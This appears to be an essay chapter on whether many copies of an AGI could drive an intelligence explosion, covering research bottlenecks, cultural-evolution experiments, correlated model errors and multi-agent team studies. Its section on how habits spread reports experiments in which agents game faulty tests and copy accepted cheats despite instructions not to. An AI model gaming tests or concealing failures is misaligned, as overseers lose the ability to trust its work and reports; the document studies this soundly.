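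All these multiples hold only if nothing else slows the researchers down. Suppose a tenth of the work can't go any faster, perhaps because it consists of waiting for experiments. Even if the rest took no time, the project would still need a tenth of its original time, so the total gain could never exceed tenfold. Speeding up the rest a thousandfold gives a total gain of 9.9 times, and speeding it up 31,600-fold gives just under 10, so the large difference between the two developers almost disappears.

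Yudkowsky's guess that researchers who think a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster fits this pattern. It amounts to assuming that about 2% of the work can't be sped up. AIs may loosen this limit by learning to do some of the slow work or finding ways around it. But once most of the thinking takes little time, shortening the remaining tenth of the work would help far more than adding another million copies.

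### Whether ideas get harder to find

The exponent φ matters because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity typically falls as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. This quantifies part of Chollet's argument that more researchers have not made science accelerate.

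*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and an economy-wide figure that corresponds to a φ of −1.4. With these values, every time the level of technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to maintain the same percentage growth. Human societies have kept growing partly by training more researchers, which takes decades.

Genewein and colleagues point out that a developer could use copying to start roughly 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. At their estimated rate of growth in computing, an 18-fold increase at constant cost would take a little over a year. They conclude that progress may slow only slightly as research gets harder. This is a good argument if the problem is a shortage of researchers, but they accept that artificial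 researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

In AI research, progress can also increase the number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the case where an AI can fully replace human AI researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so L grows in proportion to A. If thinking can substitute for experiments, the rate of progress is then proportional to A^(λ+φ). When λ + φ is more than 1, each improvement brings the next percentage gain sooner, so progress accelerates even with no new chips. When the sum is less than 1, the extra copies don't offset the growing difficulty, and progress slows.

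Economists often write the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/(1 − φ), which must exceed 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for the economy give an r of only about 0.3. It seems to be much higher for AI software. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it.

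Those are two large conditions. The estimates use limited historical data, and Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial. Researchers also got more computing power every year, so it can be hard to tell how much of their past progress came from their own ideas.

### Experiments and computing power

Whitfill and Wu try to measure how well more thinking could make up for fewer experiments. Good researchers can sometimes avoid a large experiment by designing a smaller one or choosing more carefully what to test. If they can do this without much loss, a million extra copies would be very useful even with a fixed supply of chips. But if every idea needs a large experiment, the copies would mostly wait for the same computers.

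One paper examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a firm can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the whole project.

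Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers from two versions of their model. If they measure research computing as a raw quantity, σ is 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so the companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But the largest models also grew, and a near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When they instead count how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford, σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

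The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the authors had the ratio of research computing to training computing for only one company in one year, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing on research as on training. They prefer neither result. In the second version, progress could explode only if φ were above 1, which they find fairly implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

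A lot depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that people can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and that more research might improve those predictions. A large workforce of copies could do that research. But some ideas may work in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers would need large experiments to find that out.

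Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues report that a major training run can last three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training one from scratch, or by finding training methods that reach the same ability sooner. Nobody yet knows how far either approach can go. Until these approaches improve a lot, if the copies did think thousands of times faster than people, they could spend a thousand subjective years planning between the start of a training run and its result.

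### What AI laboratories report

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with at most broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

The 26% is a better guide to speed than the 80%, since writing code is only part of research. If the 26% is a share of working time that AI now does instantly, and the other 74% takes as long as before, the whole process would be about 35% faster. METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one, which is a much larger speedup. If METR is right, much of the gain probably came from AI helping people with work they still directed closely, or from work that no one would have done without AI.

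Chan and colleagues think that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Under the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its total research output by 15%. Staff productivity would have to rise by more than that, because research also depends on inputs other than labour. There is almost no evidence on whether any recent upgrade has had such an effect, since studies of how much AI helps researchers rarely report results in a form that fits the calculation.

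## Whether copies can cooperate and learn as human societies do

More thinking doesn't by itself let a group do what none of its members can. A million copies working alone on the same problem might all produce roughly the same answer. Ngo accepts that coordination problems could limit a collective AGI, but he expects AGIs to coordinate better than people do.

### Ngo's case for coordination

Working in a group takes skill with language and an ability to model what others know and want. Ngo argues that most of the general reasons for expecting AGIs to surpass people also apply to these skills. He expects the same of cultural learning.

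A group can also change how it works more easily than anyone can redesign a brain. This matters because the rules a group follows help it solve problems, as Ngo points out in *AGIs as collectives*. A well-structured debate, for example, makes the participants' claims easier to judge. Members of a collective AGI might also exchange data much faster than human language allows.

Despite these advantages, Ngo concedes that one double-sized brain would outdo two ordinary ones. Training a group is also harder than training one system, because it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a result. If one agent's first attempts at a new skill disrupt the others, the whole group scores worse and the agent learns to stop trying. Ngo thinks this could be a particular problem for copies of an AGI that learned alone.

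The concession about brains matters less to the comparison with humanity, because humanity also consists of separate, ordinary-sized brains that communicate through language.

### The collective brain

Ngo's view of human success resembles a theory from the study of cultural evolution. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that societies produce inventions much as networks of neurons produce thoughts, with no single neuron being essential. People copy those who seem successful, so societies accumulate techniques that nobody could have invented alone and that their users need not understand. The theory explains why well-equipped brains can be of little use in isolation, and why explorers have repeatedly failed to survive where they lacked local know-how.

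On this account, the rate of innovation depends heavily on how many people are in contact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ in what they know and do. The differences matter because many inventions combine existing ideas. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* adds that large leaps usually come from luck and recombination, and rarely from reasoning about causes. That would limit how much an AGI's better reasoning could achieve without varied ideas to work on. But reasoning does seem to matter. In Derex and Boyd's experiment with people and simple learning programs (*The foundations of the human cultural niche*, 2015), human reasoning played an important part in innovation, although groups still produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time.

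In the best-known experiment on group size, published in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one in a computer game that scored the design. Over 15 rounds, the students could see their teammates' designs and scores and revise their own. Most began with tools worse than those in the video. The groups of 8 and 16 ended with tools at least as good as the video's. Those two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of a larger group may level off.

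Researchers disagree about this result. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments by four research groups that support a benefit from size, but describe the evidence from real societies as mixed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a contrary experiment, in which paper planes flew further over successive generations when each participant learned from one earlier participant, but not when each learned from two or four. The extra designs may have overloaded people's working memory, which might not be a problem for an AI that can keep thousands of pages in view.

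How a group is connected may matter as much as its size. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), 144 students mixed ingredients to make a remedy for a virtual virus. They worked in groups of six, with 72 attempts each. There were two separate lines of discovery, and the best remedies required a late discovery from each. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every attempt. In the other half, students worked in pairs, and from the midpoint individuals occasionally visited another pair.

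None of the 12 fully connected groups found both of the late discoveries, but 7 of the 12 partially connected groups did. The fully connected groups did better at first, but students usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so a whole group tended to follow whichever line succeeded first and get stuck on it. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* reports the same trade-off in a simulation. Larger populations needed about 40% less time to combine ideas from different lines, but fully connected networks took about 65% longer than random networks of the same size.

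So the fast exchange that Ngo counts as an advantage could make a collective AGI less inventive. This would be fairly easy to fix, because whoever runs the copies can decide which of them read each other's work. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Human societies took centuries to develop such institutions, but a developer could try many arrangements of copies in a week.

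### Numbers without variety

Copies would have two of the collective brain's three advantages. There could be millions of them in contact, and each new copy would receive the original's knowledge exactly. They may lack the third, variety, because they would all begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, whereas the world's eight billion people have lived different lives and learned different trades.

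Keeping groups of copies apart might not be enough to create variety. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed in the remedy experiment, all the pairs happened to pursue the same line of discovery, so they had nothing to combine. Copies of one AGI seem more likely than students to all pursue the same line.

Even different AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies, which suggests that better models may become more alike.

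Forecasting shows how costly this can be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If N forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), averaging their forecasts changes the variance of the error as follows:

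variance of the average = variance of one forecast × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging a million forecasts removes only 23% of the variance when ρ is 0.77, while averaging three removes 53% when ρ is 0.2. Three people could therefore gain more from pooling their forecasts than a million AIs could, though the AIs might still be more accurate if their individual forecasts were much better. Copies of a single model would probably be at least as alike as models from three companies, which would make the parallel penalty in research worse for copies than for people.

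Shared errors do less harm when someone can check the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a reliable check could have found correct answers that the vote missed. A collective working on mathematics has such a check because a computer can verify proofs, but a collective advising on strategy mostly lacks one.

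Copies don't have to stay identical, though. Their owners could give them different instructions, roles and memories, or train some of them further on different material. There is some evidence that different instructions make answers more varied. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 paper that argued that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests. The 2025 paper's main example was that the models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models. About 80% compared time to a river, but the rest included dozens of other comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied.

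This is encouraging about style and ideas, but more varied metaphors don't show that the models' errors have become more independent. The evidence on further training is less encouraging, because models that companies train separately, with different methods and partly different data, still make highly correlated errors. Separate experience might work better. A copy that spent a year in a hospital would know different things from one that spent it in a shipyard, provided each could retain what it learned.

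### How teams of AI agents perform

The larger-brain concession raises the question of whether a fixed amount of thinking achieves more in one agent or in several, which researchers can partly test. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total number of steps.

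The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, single agents scored 35% on average, and teams in which a coordinator assigned the work scored 63%, an improvement of 81%. One agent could look for news of a merger while others read company filings. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three members, although only the crafting needed doing, and used much of its budget on messages.

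Part of the difference may come from how well single agents already did. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and single agents scored 57% on the planning task. But this can't be the whole explanation, because single agents scored 32% at web research and the best teams improved on that by only 9%.

For tasks that can be divided, this fits Ngo's claim that AGIs could split difficult work into subtasks. For work in which each step depends on the last, it gives some support to his concession, although the single agents in the study had more steps to think with, not larger networks. The study is a strict test of collectives because it splits a fixed amount of thinking among the agents, while a developer who copies an AGI usually wants to add more. The tasks that matter most to Ngo's argument are also too hard for any one AGI,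 so a team would have more room to help.

How the teams checked their work also mattered. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by failures of coordination. By that measure, errors grew 17-fold in teams that combined their members' work without checking it, and about fourfold in teams with a coordinator. In their final results, though, teams failed only around 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

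Coordination also takes more effort in larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that build web applications, and found that the number of tokens used per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger ones. This result is about token use, not software quality, and it doesn't rule out much larger collectives, since companies with 100,000 employees also do most of their work in small teams.

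### How habits spread between agents

Cultural learning requires agents to pick up what others have discovered. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that current agents do this readily and pick up bad habits too. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

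When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others could read a file of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission accepted or rejected. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The students in the remedy experiment also copied whatever had scored well, which usually helped because the scores were accurate, whereas Vaid's agents learned from a misleading score. Labelling the same cheat as rejected made agents less likely to copy it, but most still did, perhaps because the file also showed a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still copied it.

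Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were much more likely than others to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the difference nearly disappeared. This is good when the habit is cheating, but useful habits might fade in the same way if copies could pass them on only through notes.

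Unlike the other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. So the contagion isn't inevitable, and it seems to depend on how developers train the model. This makes the choice of which model to copy very important. A human organisation usually includes some people who resist a bad practice and some who don't, but a collective made from one model might resist almost completely or hardly at all.

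The experiments also give some support to Ngo's claim that coordination rules are easy to improve. In one, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, only 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. But when the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A developer could change the rules so that warnings arrive before the check accepts anything, which would be far easier than changing the habits of a human profession.

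All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how quickly a practice can spread once it appears, but not how often one would appear in ordinary work.

### Whether copies would share goals

Ngo leaves open whether the members of a collective AGI would want to cooperate in pursuit of larger goals. In *AGIs as collectives*, he says that the members' goals might pull the group in different directions, so he thinks a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence. He adds that competition between members could have the opposite effect and push the group towards dangerous behaviour.

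Identical training doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two agents can have the same goal and still be rivals. Suppose training leaves an AGI wanting people to approve of its own work. Each copy would want approval for its own work, so two copies competing for one assignment would have opposing interests. If the AGI instead wanted to cure a disease, its copies would all want the same result and could disagree only about how to achieve it. Copies that belonged to competing companies, as Hanson expects, might work against each other in either case.

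Copies could also become less alike through experience. The agents in each of Vaid's networks ran the same model and had the same rule against cheating, yet some followed it and others didn't, depending partly on what they had read. The measures that would make copies think more independently, such as separate memories and roles, might also make their aims diverge. Sometimes that would be useful. For example, a copy that reviews another's code does a better job if it doesn't care whether the code gets accepted.

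People cooperate without sharing all their goals, because pay, law and reputation often give them reason to. Ngo expects the members of a collective AGI to cooperate for similar reasons. Copies wouldn't need identical goals to cooperate this way, but someone would have to design incentives that work on AGIs, and there is little evidence yet about which incentives would work.
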